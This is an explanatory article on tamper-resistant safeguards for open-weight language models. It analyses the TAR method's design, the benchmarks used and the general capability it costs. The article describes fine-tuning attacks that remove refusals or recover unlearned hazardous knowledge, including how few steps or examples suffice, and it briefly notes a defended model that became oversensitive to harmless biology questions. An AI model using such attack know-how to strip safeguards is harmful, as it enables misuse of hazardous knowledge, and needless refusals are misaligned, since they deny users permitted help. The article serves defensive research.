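# General capability loss in language models trained for tamper resistance

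## What tamper resistance is and how general capability is measured

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard inside an AI model survives later changes to that model. It matters mainly for open-weight language models, whose weights (the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves) anyone can download and change. Researchers have developed training methods intended to make it hard to restore dangerous knowledge to these models or remove their refusals. This training often makes the model worse at ordinary knowledge, reasoning and writing, even before anyone attacks it. This side effect, a drop in the model's score on tasks unrelated to the safeguard, is called capability loss.

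### Why fine-tuning removes safeguards

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can filter prompts and answers, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can do none of this for a downloaded copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who holds the weights can switch off an external filter, and that the developer cannot recall the copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a November document from the governance organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, concludes that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release, so the remaining risk depends largely on whether that training survives further training.

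Refusal training usually doesn't survive further fine-tuning. A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict trillions of words of text. It learns to refuse later, through fine-tuning, which is a much shorter round of training on chosen examples. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights, so anyone who has them can undo the refusal training by fine-tuning again on different examples. There is also little to undo. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 post by Thinking Machines, the company behind the open-weight Inkling models, cites research showing that refusal training acts mostly on the first few words of an answer. It also cites work that removed refusals using a single direction in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes as it processes text.

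Some developers use unlearning, which tries to delete the knowledge itself, but it has mostly turned out to hide the knowledge. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the effects of leading unlearning methods. Ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model virology, so the virology must still have been in the weights.

Tampering means modifying a model's weights or internal activations. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) define it this way in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, and Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) adopt the same definition in *TamperBench*, a test suite for defended and undefended models. The usual form is fine-tuning, which can be harmful even without hostile intent. For example, a hospital or bank that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless data can unintentionally weaken its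 refusals.

Researchers commonly measure the size of an attack in steps, where one step is one update of the weights on a small batch of examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that safeguards added after pretraining had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps. Casper and colleagues put the best independently confirmed result at several hundred steps, well below what developers of defenses often report. Any safeguard will fail given enough data and steps, so tamper resistance is meant only to make an attack expensive. The added expense is modest at present, since Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

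### The two aims, and why a useless model passes

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the paper that introduced the defense called TAR (tampering attack resistance), set the problem out formally. Write θ_G for the weights of the released model with safeguard G built in. The developer wants three quantities to be high:

- safety(θ_G), the safety score at release
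- capability(θ_G), the score on everything else at release
- safety(attack(θ_G)), the safety score after an attack, for a broad range of attacks

The attacker can change the weights in any way but has a limited budget, for example 500 steps of fine-tuning. Someone who could spend a large fraction of the original pretraining cost would train their own model instead.

The meaning of "safety" depends on whether the defense aims to remove hazardous knowledge or to keep refusals in place. To remove knowledge, the developer picks two sets of data or test questions: a forget set on the unwanted subject, and a retain set on which the model should stay as good as before. Safety is then the error rate on the forget questions, and capability is the accuracy on the retain questions. For defenses that keep refusals in place, safety is the share of attempts to extract a harmful answer that fail, and Tamirisa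 and colleagues measure capability by the quality of the model's conversation.

If the developer overwrites the weights with random noise, the model produces gibberish. It therefore never gives a harmful answer, and it does no better than guessing on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning cannot repair it, because repair would amount to pretraining from scratch. This defense is very effective by either definition of safety, but the model is no longer useful, as Tamirisa and colleagues observe when they raise the case.

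The example is extreme, but milder cases are a real problem. A defense that somewhat damages the whole model will also lower its score on the forget set, and may slow an attacker down. Safety scores alone are not enough to distinguish this damage from precise removal. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) defines a tamper-resistant model as one that upholds its safety constraints during adversarial fine-tuning while keeping its general capabilities.

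### The tests

Six measures account for most of the evidence on capability loss.

| Test | What the model has to do | What the score reflects | Result of pure guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Choose among four answers to expert questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity | Knowledge close to the hazardous kind (the usual forget set) | 25% |
| MMLU | Choose among four answers in 57 subjects | Broad knowledge, with some reasoning (the usual retain set) | 25% |
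| MMLU-Pro | Choose among up to ten answers to harder questions | Knowledge and multi-step reasoning | Slightly over 10% |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible of four endings to a short passage | Everyday reasoning about what happens next | 25% |
| MT-Bench | Answer open questions over two turns, for a grade from 1 to 10 by another language model | Fluency, relevance and conversational skill | No chance level; the lowest grade is 1 |
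| Perplexity | Predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text | Quality of prediction, a rough sign of fluency; lower is better | The size of the vocabulary, if every token gets equal probability |

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 questions that test the expert knowledge surrounding hazardous facts, on the theory that a model without this knowledge will also lack the facts themselves. Tamirisa and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, answered 70.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly with no defense, but only 47.8% of the chemical and 46.4% of the cybersecurity questions. In those last two subjects, even a model that forgot everything relevant and scored 25%, the rate expected from guessing, would lose little more than 20 points.

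For each hazardous subject, Tamirisa and colleagues use MMLU without the related subjects as the retain set, so a biosecurity defense is tested on law and history but not on neighboring biology. This is a reasonable way to check whether unrelated knowledge survives, but a model could lose a good deal of harmless biology without lowering its retain score.

Perplexity is the one measure in the table with a formula behind it. If the model gives the correct next token probability p₁, then p₂, and so on through a text of N tokens,

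perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Perplexity is calculated on text the model didn't write, so it measures how well the model predicts that text and only indirectly how well it writes.

This set of tests covers fluency, the ability to write coherent and relevant text, least well. A multiple-choice test may require only a single letter from the model, or may just compare the probabilities it assigns to four letters. Only MT-Bench grades free writing, and independent testers have found fluency failures in defended models that did not show up in multiple-choice scores.

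Hossain and colleagues include instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding in their test suite, but their reported experiments use only MMLU-Pro because, they argue, the scores move together. When tampering cut a model's MMLU-Pro score by 10% or more, the scores on four other tests, including MT-Bench, also fell by that much in 79–89% of cases. This shows that a fall in MMLU-Pro usually comes with a fall on other tests. It does not show how often a model's writing gets much worse while its MMLU-Pro score holds steady, which is the more important concern for fluency.

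Sampling error also affects benchmark scores. Hossain and colleagues use 560 MMLU-Pro questions to save computing time. For a model that scores around 45%, a sample of that size gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a gap of a point or two between models is weak evidence that their capabilities differ.

### How to state a loss

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. Researchers do not always report changes in percentage points, which causes confusion. The 10% in the correlation above is a relative drop, so a model that starts at 45% would fall to 40.5%, a drop of 4.5 points.

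Neither version allows for guessing. On a four-option test a model with no knowledge whatever still gets 25%, so the stretch between 0 and 25 is not capability that anyone can lose. The share of above-chance accuracy lost corrects for this:

share lost = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

A hypothetical model scores 65% on a four-option test, and 55% after a developer trains a defense into it. It has lost 10 percentage points, or about 15% of its original score. Guessing would score 25%, so the model started 40 points above chance and lost a quarter of that margin. On a ten-option test, where chance is 10%, the same two scores would be a loss of 10 points out of 55, or about 18% of the margin.

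So a 10-point drop on MMLU is a larger loss than a 10-point drop from the same starting score on MMLU-Pro. The formula doesn't apply to MT-Bench or perplexity, which have no chance score in this sense. It can also give a loss of more than 100%, because a model that fails to produce readable answers scores below chance.

### Loss before and after an attack

Unless otherwise noted, capability loss here means loss in the released model, measured before any attack. It affects everyone who uses the model, including people who have no intention of tampering with it.

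Capability loss after an attack is a different quantity, and a defense may have little to do with it, because fine-tuning alone can severely damage a model. Hossain and colleagues searched for the attack settings that made Qwen3-8B, a model with no added defense, as harmful as possible, regardless of the effect on its other abilities. Its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. They doubt that such a model would be much help to a criminal, so they count an attack as successful only if the model complies with more harmful requests and keeps at least 90% of its MMLU-Pro score.

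A defender can meet that criterion if the safeguard holds or if the model becomes useless during the attack. Some defenses deliberately aim for the second outcome. The lost capability hurts the attacker, as the defender intends, but it might also hurt a hospital that fine-tunes the model for legitimate reasons. Scores taken only at the start and end of an attack can also mislead, since an attacker can stop partway and keep whichever version works best. Dahlgren and Muhamed therefore track the model throughout fine-tuning.

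### Current practice

Most developers of leading open-weight models publish nothing about tamper resistance. From the organisations that released a foundation model in 2025, Casper and colleagues took the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and read the documentation for each one's most popular release that year. These releases included Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma3. Six of the ten described some curation of training data for safety, one (OpenAI's gpt-oss) came with tampering evaluations, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have done such work without reporting it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) had found the same lack of published evaluations.

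That survey stops in October 2025. Since then, Thinking Machines has released its Inkling models. Before the release, it fine-tuned versions of them to comply with harmful requests and concluded that these versions added no material risk beyond existing open models. The company does not treat refusals as a durable safeguard, and its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists tamper-resistant training as an open research question. In October 2026, the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lab removed cyberattack material from the training data, and that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on an in-house hacking test, against 90.5% for a version trained with that material included.

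Tse and colleagues now call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning necessary for open-weight release, and list tamper resistance among the central unsolved technical problems. Z.AI's name is on that document, although its GLM-4.5 was one of the nine models in the survey whose documentation mentioned no tampering evaluation.

The evidence on how much general capability tamper resistance removes therefore comes from small research models. Tamirisa and colleagues built TAR into Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The defended models that Hossain and colleagues tested all have about 8 billion parameters, and the 32- and 70-billion-parameter models they attacked were all undefended. Kimi K3, the model that Moonshot upgraded in October, has nearly 3 trillion parameters, more than 300 times as many as the defended models. It is mostly guesswork whether a defense that removes a quarter of an 8-billion-parameter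 model's above-chance accuracy would remove more, less or about the same from a model of Kimi K3's size.

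## Tampering attack resistance (TAR): the method and the losses its authors measured

Before a model is released, TAR fine-tunes copies of it hundreds of times, the way an attacker would. After each simulated attack, it adjusts the original model so that a similar attack would be less effective. In an October 2024 talk on behalf of Tamirisa and colleagues, Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety described the method as adversarial training in which the adversary changes the model's parameters instead of its inputs. The group used it to make four separate versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one each for biosecurity, chemical security, cybersecurity and refusals.

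In machine learning, a loss is a number that training is meant to lower. Its gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, so training moves the weights in the opposite direction.

### The initial safeguard: random mapping

The first stage suppresses the unwanted knowledge without making the suppression durable. For the three knowledge models, Tamirisa and colleagues use a technique they call random mapping. It gives each token a fixed random vector, then trains the model so that its hidden states (the activations that each layer passes on) line up with those vectors on forget text:

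loss = average over forget text of [ 1 − |cos(h_θ(x), r(x))| ] + L_LM(θ; retain text)

h_θ(x) is the hidden states of a model with weights θ on text x, and r(x) is the random vectors. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when two vectors point the same way, so the first term is smallest when the hidden states point the same way as the random vectors and carry only noise. L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token (the logarithm of perplexity), and including it keeps the model working on everything else.

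The biosecurity forget set covers much more than weapons. Tamirisa and colleagues took biology passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and used another language model to label each one as cellular biology or not. They put the 7,558 cellular biology passages in the forget set and the other 42,426 in the retain set. They also added 54,258 passages from a second biology dataset to the forget set. The training therefore suppresses much ordinary cell biology, which the retain score doesn't cover.

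### The inner loop and the outer update

The second stage makes the suppression harder to undo. For the knowledge models it repeats the following cycle 750 times:

1. Pick one of several simulated attackers. The biosecurity version has six, which differ in their data and in how large a change they make at each step.
2. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model for 64 steps on forget text, or first on retain text and then on forget text.
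3. At intervals along the way, for example every fourth step, compute the tamper-resistance loss L_TR on forget text that the attacker has not trained on. Average the gradients into g_TR.
4. Throw the copy away and go back to the weights from before the attack. Compute the gradient of the retain loss there, g_retain.
5. Update the real model: θ_new = θ − η · (λ_TR · g_TR + λ_retain · g_retain), where η is the size of the step.

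The simulated attack is the inner loop, and the update to the real model is part of the outer loop. Measuring at intervals saves a lot of computing, because one run of 64 steps can replace separate attacks of 4 steps, 8 steps and so on. Even so, 750 cycles require 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning, all later discarded, to produce 750 updates to the real model. Tamirisa and colleagues ran the training on eight high-end GPUs.

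Step 3 hides a mathematical difficulty. Write θ′ = attack(θ) for the weights after the simulated attack. The developer can easily compute how L_TR would respond to a change in θ′, but only θ is under the developer's control. The chain rule connects the two:

∇_θ L_TR(θ′) = (∂θ′/∂θ)ᵀ · ∇_θ′ L_TR(θ′)

The matrix ∂θ′/∂θ describes how each weight before the attack affects each weight after it. For an attack of one plain gradient step of size α, it equals I − αH, where I is the identity matrix and H contains the second derivatives of the attacker's loss. For an attack of 64 steps, it is the product of 64 such matrices, each with 8 billion rows and columns, which is too large to compute directly.

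TAR avoids the problem by treating the attack as a fixed shift: θ′ = θ + δ, with δ held constant. The matrix then becomes the identity, as Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, spell out:

∇_θ L_TR ≈ ∇_θ′ L_TR

Under this first-order approximation, training finds the change that would most hurt the attacked copy and applies it to the unattacked model. This doesn't account for how a different starting point would change the attack's path. Nothing in g_TR limits the change to forbidden knowledge, so if it also damages the model's performance in law or arithmetic, only the retain loss can counteract that.

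### The full objective

Put together, the second stage looks for the weights that minimize

λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

where E is the average over simulated attacks, D_TR the forget data and D_retain the retain data. The tamper-resistance weight λ_TR is 4 in the main experiments and λ_retain is 1. The final version of the paper lowers λ_TR to 3 for chemical security. A higher λ_TR gives more resistance and less retained accuracy.

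The retain loss has two parts:

L_retain = average over retain text of [ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_ref(x)‖² ]

The first part is next-token prediction again. The second is the squared distance between the model's hidden states and those of a reference model on the same text. The second part is stricter, because a model could still predict the next word well after its internal processing had changed a great deal. The retain text mixes the non-cellular biology passages with Magpie-Align, a collection of instructions and answers that its makers generated by prompting language models.

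Tamirisa and colleagues' equation uses the model after random mapping as the reference, but their pseudocode uses the original Llama model. If the reference is the model after random mapping, the second stage trains the model to preserve any general capability loss from the first stage.

Both parts of the retain loss apply to the model before any attack, so the objective does not protect general ability after one. Attacked TAR models do score low on retain questions.

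### Why TAR maximizes entropy

An attacker who fine-tunes on forbidden text tries to lower the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The obvious choice for L_TR would be this loss with the sign reversed, so that the defender tries to raise the cross-entropy. Earlier work on small text classifiers did this.

One problem is that −ln p has no upper limit. It is 6.9 when p is one in a thousand and 13.8 when p is one in a million, and training can keep raising it until the model breaks down. The other problem appeared when Tamirisa and colleagues maximized a capped version of the attacker's loss. The model learned to make that loss spike during the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the loss was low again by the later steps, so this barely delayed the attacker.

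TAR instead maximizes entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens:

entropy = −( p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_V ln p_V )

Entropy does have a maximum, ln V, which it reaches when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. For Llama-3's 128,256 tokens, this is about 11.76, and the attacker's loss is then also 11.76, whatever the correct token is. With the entropy loss, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any of the 64 steps. The resistance also held against some much longer attacks. In one test of 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, a perplexity of about 1,100. The same attack defeated an ordinary unlearning method in under 20 steps.

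Some evidence suggests that the choice of loss also affects general capability. Tamirisa and colleagues adapted two older defenses, MLAC and SOPHON, to language models. Both target the attacker's cross-entropy loss. The MLAC model for biosecurity scored 49.1% on the retain questions, and the one for cybersecurity scored only 36.0%. The three SOPHON models scored between 23.3% and 27.2%, about the level of random guessing. Although these models were useless, SOPHON did better than TAR on the biosecurity safety test, where attackers averaged only 28.3%.

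This comparison can't establish that entropy makes the difference, because the adapted methods differ from TAR in other ways. TAR's own developers also did the adapting, for a kind of model the methods were never designed for.

### Losses on MMLU

The final results cover up to 26 fine-tuning attacks per subject. The table compares TAR with RMU, an unlearning method that also pushes hidden states on forget text toward random vectors but uses no simulated attacks. The share of above-chance accuracy lost comes from applying the earlier formula to the retain scores, with chance at 25%.

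| Subject | Defense | Retain accuracy | Share of above-chance accuracy lost | Forget accuracy at release | Forget accuracy after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | None | 67.3% | – | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| | RMU | 65.8% | 4% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| | TAR | 54.7% | 30% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | None | 68.2% | – | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| | RMU | 67.6% | 1% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
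| | TAR | 56.5% | 27% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | None | 68.2% | – | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| | RMU | 66.8% | 3% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| | TAR | 60.7% | 17% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

TAR lowered scores by 12.6 points in biosecurity, 11.7 in chemical security and 7.5 in cybersecurity, an average of 10.6. On average, the models lost about a quarter of the amount by which they had scored above random guessing.

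Tamirisa and colleagues also tested three other unlearning methods. Across all four methods and all three subjects, the loss ranged from 0.6 to 2.3 points, with an average of 1.5. So suppressing the knowledge is cheap by this measure, at least if nobody tries to bring it back. Once attacked, the four biosecurity models returned to between 61% and 66% on the forget questions. That is 80–90% of the undefended model's margin above chance, against 22% for TAR. (In chemical security, two of the four methods had removed nothing in the first place.)

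RMU is the fairest baseline for measuring how much general capability TAR loses by resisting tampering, because RMU suppresses the same knowledge. In biosecurity, TAR's retain accuracy was 11.1 points lower than RMU's, and attackers scored 29.7 points lower on the forget questions. In chemical security the differences were 11.1 and 18.9 points, and in cybersecurity they were 6.1 and 13.6. TAR therefore lost about one point of general knowledge for every two points of added protection.

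The loss of general capability is much more certain than the protection, which depends on the attack someone tries. When Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks on the biosecurity model with different random seeds, the best run of each recovered more than 60% accuracy.

Some of the lost accuracy may be fairly easy to recover. In an earlier version of the paper, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned two TAR models on harmless economics texts for 800 steps. Accuracy on MMLU's economics questions rose from 56.7% to 64.2% for the biosecurity model and from 56.8% to 62.2% for the cybersecurity model, while forget accuracy hardly changed. They reasonably present this as evidence that users can still adapt a TAR model to their own purposes. But they did not report the same fine-tuning on an undefended model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models recovered old knowledge or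 learned something new.

### The contaminated retain data

The group published earlier figures before those above. Tamirisa and colleagues submitted the paper on August 1, 2024, released code and models within a week, and last revised the paper on February 10, 2025. On October 14, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) announced in *tamper-resistance*, the project's code repository, that they had found contamination in the instruction-following part of the retain data. They fixed the data, trained a new biosecurity model and asked other researchers to use it for evaluations.

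Contamination of this kind can directly undermine the defense. The retain loss preserves whatever is in the retain data, so if some of that data teaches the model to answer questions on the forbidden subject, the retain loss works against the other half of the objective. Tests by Qi and colleagues fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. In the standard multiple-choice format, the first released model scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in a chat format and read the model's full answers, it got more than 45% right. The retrained model no longer had this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

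The retain score does not reflect any of this. For the biosecurity model, it is 54.9% in the earlier version of the paper and 54.7% in the final version.

The cybersecurity score changed far more, rising from 55.8% to 60.7%, while the chemical score fell from 57.9% to 56.5%. Cybersecurity had tied with biosecurity for the largest loss in the earlier version, at 12.4 points, but it has the smallest loss in the final version. The data correction may not explain this reversal, because Tamirisa and colleagues also changed other settings between versions, including the set of simulated attackers for cybersecurity. The final table doesn't show that protecting cybersecurity knowledge inherently causes less loss of general capability, because each retain score describes a single trained model, and a different training run could plausibly move it by several points.

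### The refusal version and the claim that capabilities are "largely preserved"

For refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues take L_TR from direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to train a model to prefer one over the other. Entropy is the wrong goal here because a refusal has to be coherent. The simulated attacker fine-tunes the copy on harmful answers for 64 steps, and L_TR then measures how far the attacked copy still prefers a refusal to the harmful answer. This stage is much shorter, with 100 outer updates instead of 750, and λ_TR is only 0.1.

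Even this lighter training made the model worse at conversation. Its MT-Bench score fell from 8.1 to 6.3, although the paper's text gives the drop as 1.7, possibly because of rounding. The 6.3 was measured after Tamirisa and colleagues had followed the tamper-resistance training with 100 steps of ordinary instruction training to improve the model's general abilities, so the damage from TAR training alone was presumably larger.

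TAR reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded after an attack from 72.5% to 63.9%. Before any attack, however, the TAR model was worse at conversation than the original model and about twice as likely to comply with a harmful request (31.4%, up from 14.7%). Tamirisa and colleagues say that behavior before an attack was not their priority, and suggest combining TAR with a stronger initial safeguard.

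They nonetheless conclude that "benign capabilities are largely preserved" because 6.3 is higher than the grades of some fairly capable open-weight models. This shows that the model is still usable, but showing that it kept its abilities would require comparing it with the same model before the defense, when it scored 1.8 points higher.

The paper also calls TAR's grade comparable to those of other defenses. Two of them have similar grades, but they were built on other models. R2D2, built on Zephyr-7B, scored 6.0, and representation noising, built on Llama-2-7B, scored 6.2. Their grades therefore can't be used to judge how much capability Llama-3 loses when a defense is applied. Circuit breaking, which turns hidden states on harmful text away from their original direction, was the only competing defense built on the same Llama-3 model. It scored 8.0, a loss of 0.1, but gave no protection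 against fine-tuning.

Tamirisa and colleagues also describe the knowledge results generously. In a figure caption in the published paper, they write that TAR is far more resistant than earlier methods at "similar levels of general capability", but their main table shows the biosecurity model 10 to 11 points below every unlearning method they compared it with. Mazeika was more direct in the October talk, where he said there was "a degradation in benign performance on MMLU". For the refusal model, they left the full effect on capabilities to future work.

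## Which part of TAR training costs capability, and how the cost rises with its strength

TAR's biosecurity model scored 12.6 points below the original Llama model on the retain questions. To see how much each stage contributes to this drop, Tamirisa and colleagues also trained one model with only the initial safeguard (random mapping) and another with only the second stage, adversarial training.

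| Biosecurity model | Retain accuracy | Points lost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost | Forget accuracy at release | Forget accuracy after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 67.3% | – | – | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7% | 7.6 | 18% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Adversarial training only | 62.5% | 4.8 | 11% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both (full TAR) | 54.7% | 12.6 | 30% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

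The separate losses from each stage add up to 12.4 points, almost exactly the loss from the full method. This suggests that the stages reduce capability independently, and that the initial safeguard causes about 60% of the loss.

The close match is probably partly luck. Sampling error is small, about 0.4 points per score, because the retain set has well over 10,000 questions. But each row describes one trained model, and a second training run might score differently. Other rules also fit about as well. For example, if each stage removed a fixed share of the remaining above-chance accuracy, the full model would score 55.8%, only 1.1 points above its actual score.

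### Random mapping is an expensive initial safeguard

A loss of 7.6 points is a lot for a stage that gives almost no lasting protection. The forget set covers a great deal of ordinary cell biology, but this may not fully explain the loss. Tamirisa and colleagues used the same two biology collections to train a model with LLMU, an unlearning method that raises the model's prediction loss on forget text, and that model lost only 1.8 points. LLMU suppressed the knowledge nearly as well as random mapping, with scores on the forget questions of 29.9% and 27.3% respectively at release. After attacks, the scores were nearly equal, at 61.3% for LLMU and 61.6% for random mapping.

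So the breadth of the forget set can't account for most of the loss. Random mapping, or the way Tamirisa and colleagues tuned it, seems to do more damage than unlearning requires. If the losses are additive, a version of TAR that started from LLMU would lose about 6.6 points instead of 12.6. Tamirisa and colleagues note that TAR can start from many kinds of safeguard, but all three of their finished models for restricting knowledge start from random mapping.

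### What each stage buys

Adversarial training provides nearly all of the resistance. Adding it to the initial safeguard lowers forget accuracy after attack by 26.4 points, from 61.6% to 35.2%, and lowers retain accuracy by 5.0 points. The model therefore loses about one point of general knowledge for every five points of protection. This is a better rate than in the comparison with RMU, which also counted the damage from random mapping and found a loss of about one point for every two.

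The initial safeguard adds almost nothing to resistance. Forget accuracy after attack is 35.5% without it and 35.2% with it. In an early version of the paper, Tamirisa and colleagues called this stage important for strong tamper resistance. They dropped that claim from the main text of the published version, where they say instead that the stage matters for behavior before an attack. In the caption of their ablation table, they still call both stages critical for tamper resistance, which is inconsistent with the numbers in the table.

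Before an attack the initial safeguard matters a great deal. The model with only adversarial training answers 47.3% of the forget questions at release, and attacks bring it *down* to 35.5% on average. Nobody who wanted the knowledge would attack such a model. They would use it as downloaded. The relevant figure is therefore the higher of the two scores, before or after attack:

accessible forget accuracy = max(accuracy at release, accuracy after attack)

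By this measure, adding the initial safeguard lowers the accessible accuracy from 47.3% to 35.2%. That is a gain of 12.1 points for 7.8 points of retain accuracy, or about two-thirds of a point for each point of protection. (A skilled attacker would also choose the best attack, not an average one, so 35.2% is generous to the defense.)

Adversarial training removed about half of the unattacked model's above-chance accuracy on the forget questions, leaving it at 47.3%, even though the tamper-resistance loss is measured only on attacked copies. This is unsurprising because the first-order approximation applies changes aimed at the attacked copy directly to the original. The 4.8-point loss on unrelated questions may have the same cause.

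### Raising the tamper-resistance weight

Tamirisa and colleagues also varied the tamper-resistance weight, λ_TR, while keeping the retain weight, λ_retain, at 1. The ratio of the weights matters more than their absolute size because TAR uses a variant of AdamW, an optimizer that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. Multiplying both weights by ten would therefore change very little. Raising only λ_TR from 1 to 4 makes the model more resistant but also reduces the retain data's influence on each update.

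Tamirisa and colleagues report results for both of these weights. The model with only the initial safeguard can serve as a rough starting point.

| Training after the initial safeguard | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy after attack | Retain points lost per point of protection, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 61.6% | – |
| λ_TR = 1 | 62.5% | 39.9% | No loss (retain accuracy rises by 2.8 points) |
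| λ_TR = 4 | 54.7% | 35.2% | 1.7 |

Going from 1 to 4 costs 7.8 points of retain accuracy and gains 4.7 points of protection:

(62.5 − 54.7) / (39.9 − 35.2) = 7.8 / 4.7 ≈ 1.7

Raising the weight brings quickly diminishing returns. At a weight of 1, the model has 82% of the protection that adversarial training provides at a weight of 4, and it loses 4.8 points of general capability relative to the undefended model instead of 12.6. On these figures, a developer who cared at all about general capability would struggle to justify the higher weight.

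Tamirisa and colleagues describe the gain from the higher weight as "nearly 10.0%", but their table shows a difference of 4.7 percentage points, or a relative fall of 12%. The phrase may be left over from an earlier version of the results. It would fit a different experiment in the same appendix, where adding one more kind of simulated attacker lowered average forget accuracy after attack by 9.7 points, from 44.9% to 35.2%.

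The 4.7-point benefit is an average over attacks with very different outcomes. Of the 26 attacks on the final biosecurity model, 18 left forget accuracy at 30% or lower, while the other eight raised it to between 43% and 68%. If one attack went from succeeding, at around 65%, to failing completely, at 25%, the average would fall by about 1.5 points. Quadrupling the weight therefore lowered the average about as much as stopping three of the 26 attacks would.

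Two weights are too few to establish the shape of the curve, and both results come from single training runs on one 8-billion-parameter model in one subject. The loss might rise steadily between 1 and 4, or it might stay small until 3 and then jump. Results from the other subjects don't help much, because a given λ_TR evidently doesn't correspond to a fixed loss. The cybersecurity model, also trained at a weight of 4, lost far less than the biosecurity model. The chemical security model lost slightly more at a weight of 3 than an earlier version had lost at 4, although the training data also changed between the two versions.

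### The missing control

Retain accuracy rises from 59.7% with the initial safeguard alone to 62.5% with the full method at a weight of 1. This is odd, because adversarial training was expected to reduce capability.

The likely explanation is that every update in adversarial training also includes some training on retain text, which could restore part of any general knowledge that random mapping had disturbed but not erased. This recovery would outweigh the new damage at a weight of 1 but not at a weight of 4.

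If so, the 5.0-point loss from adversarial training is a net figure, and the resistance itself reduces capability by more than that. To measure this larger loss, one would start from the model with the initial safeguard and run the same 750 updates on the same retain data with λ_TR set to zero. Tamirisa and colleagues don't report such a run. It would take far less compute than the others because there would be no attacks to simulate.

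Write R(λ) for the retain accuracy after 750 updates at weight λ. The cost of resistance is then

cost(λ) = R(0) − R(λ)

R(0) is unknown, but two assumptions put limits on it. The first is that training for resistance doesn't improve the model on unrelated questions, so R(0) is at least R(1), or 62.5%. The second is that practice on retain text doesn't make the model better than the original Llama, so R(0) is at most 67.3%. The cost of resistance at a weight of 4 then lies between these two values:

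62.5 − 54.7 = 7.8 points

67.3 − 54.7 = 12.6 points

The rest of the 12.6-point total, at most 4.8 points, is damage from the initial safeguard that the retain data could not repair. The initial safeguard would therefore account for no more than 38% of the final loss, and the resistance gradient for at least 62%. The obvious reading of the ablations is the reverse, with the initial safeguard accounting for 60%.

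Adversarial training without the initial safeguard lowered capability by only 4.8 points. This result fits this account poorly, because adversarial training would have to do more damage in combination with the safeguard than it does alone. That may be true, since the safeguard has already disturbed the model, or the difference may be variation between training runs. Still, the assumptions behind the range are fairly mild, and the fact that 7.6 and 4.8 add up almost exactly to the total loss looks more like a coincidence than a real division of the loss.

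### Which model the retain loss anchors to

The retain loss penalizes changes in hidden states relative to a reference model, and how much repair to expect depends on which model that is. The paper's equation uses the model after random mapping, while the pseudocode uses the original Llama. The surrounding text is ambiguous, because it calls the reference "the base model" but uses the symbol for the model after random mapping.

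Adversarial training starts from the model after random mapping, which scored 59.7%. If that model is also the reference, the penalty and its gradient are zero at the start. Once the hidden states move, the penalty pulls them back toward the damaged model, which tends to preserve the damage. If the original Llama is the reference, the penalty is positive from the start and repairs the damage by pulling the hidden states on retain text back to where they were before random mapping.

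The published scores are mixed evidence on whether the reference was the original model or the one damaged by random mapping. If it was the original, adversarial training should undo some of that damage, making the combined capability loss smaller than the sum of the separate losses. It isn't smaller at a weight of 4, which slightly favors the damaged model, but the rise to 62.5% at a weight of 1 slightly favors the original. Neither result is strong evidence, because the retain loss also includes ordinary next-token prediction, which can repair knowledge with either reference. The version without an initial safeguard can't distinguish the two candidates, because there they are the same model.

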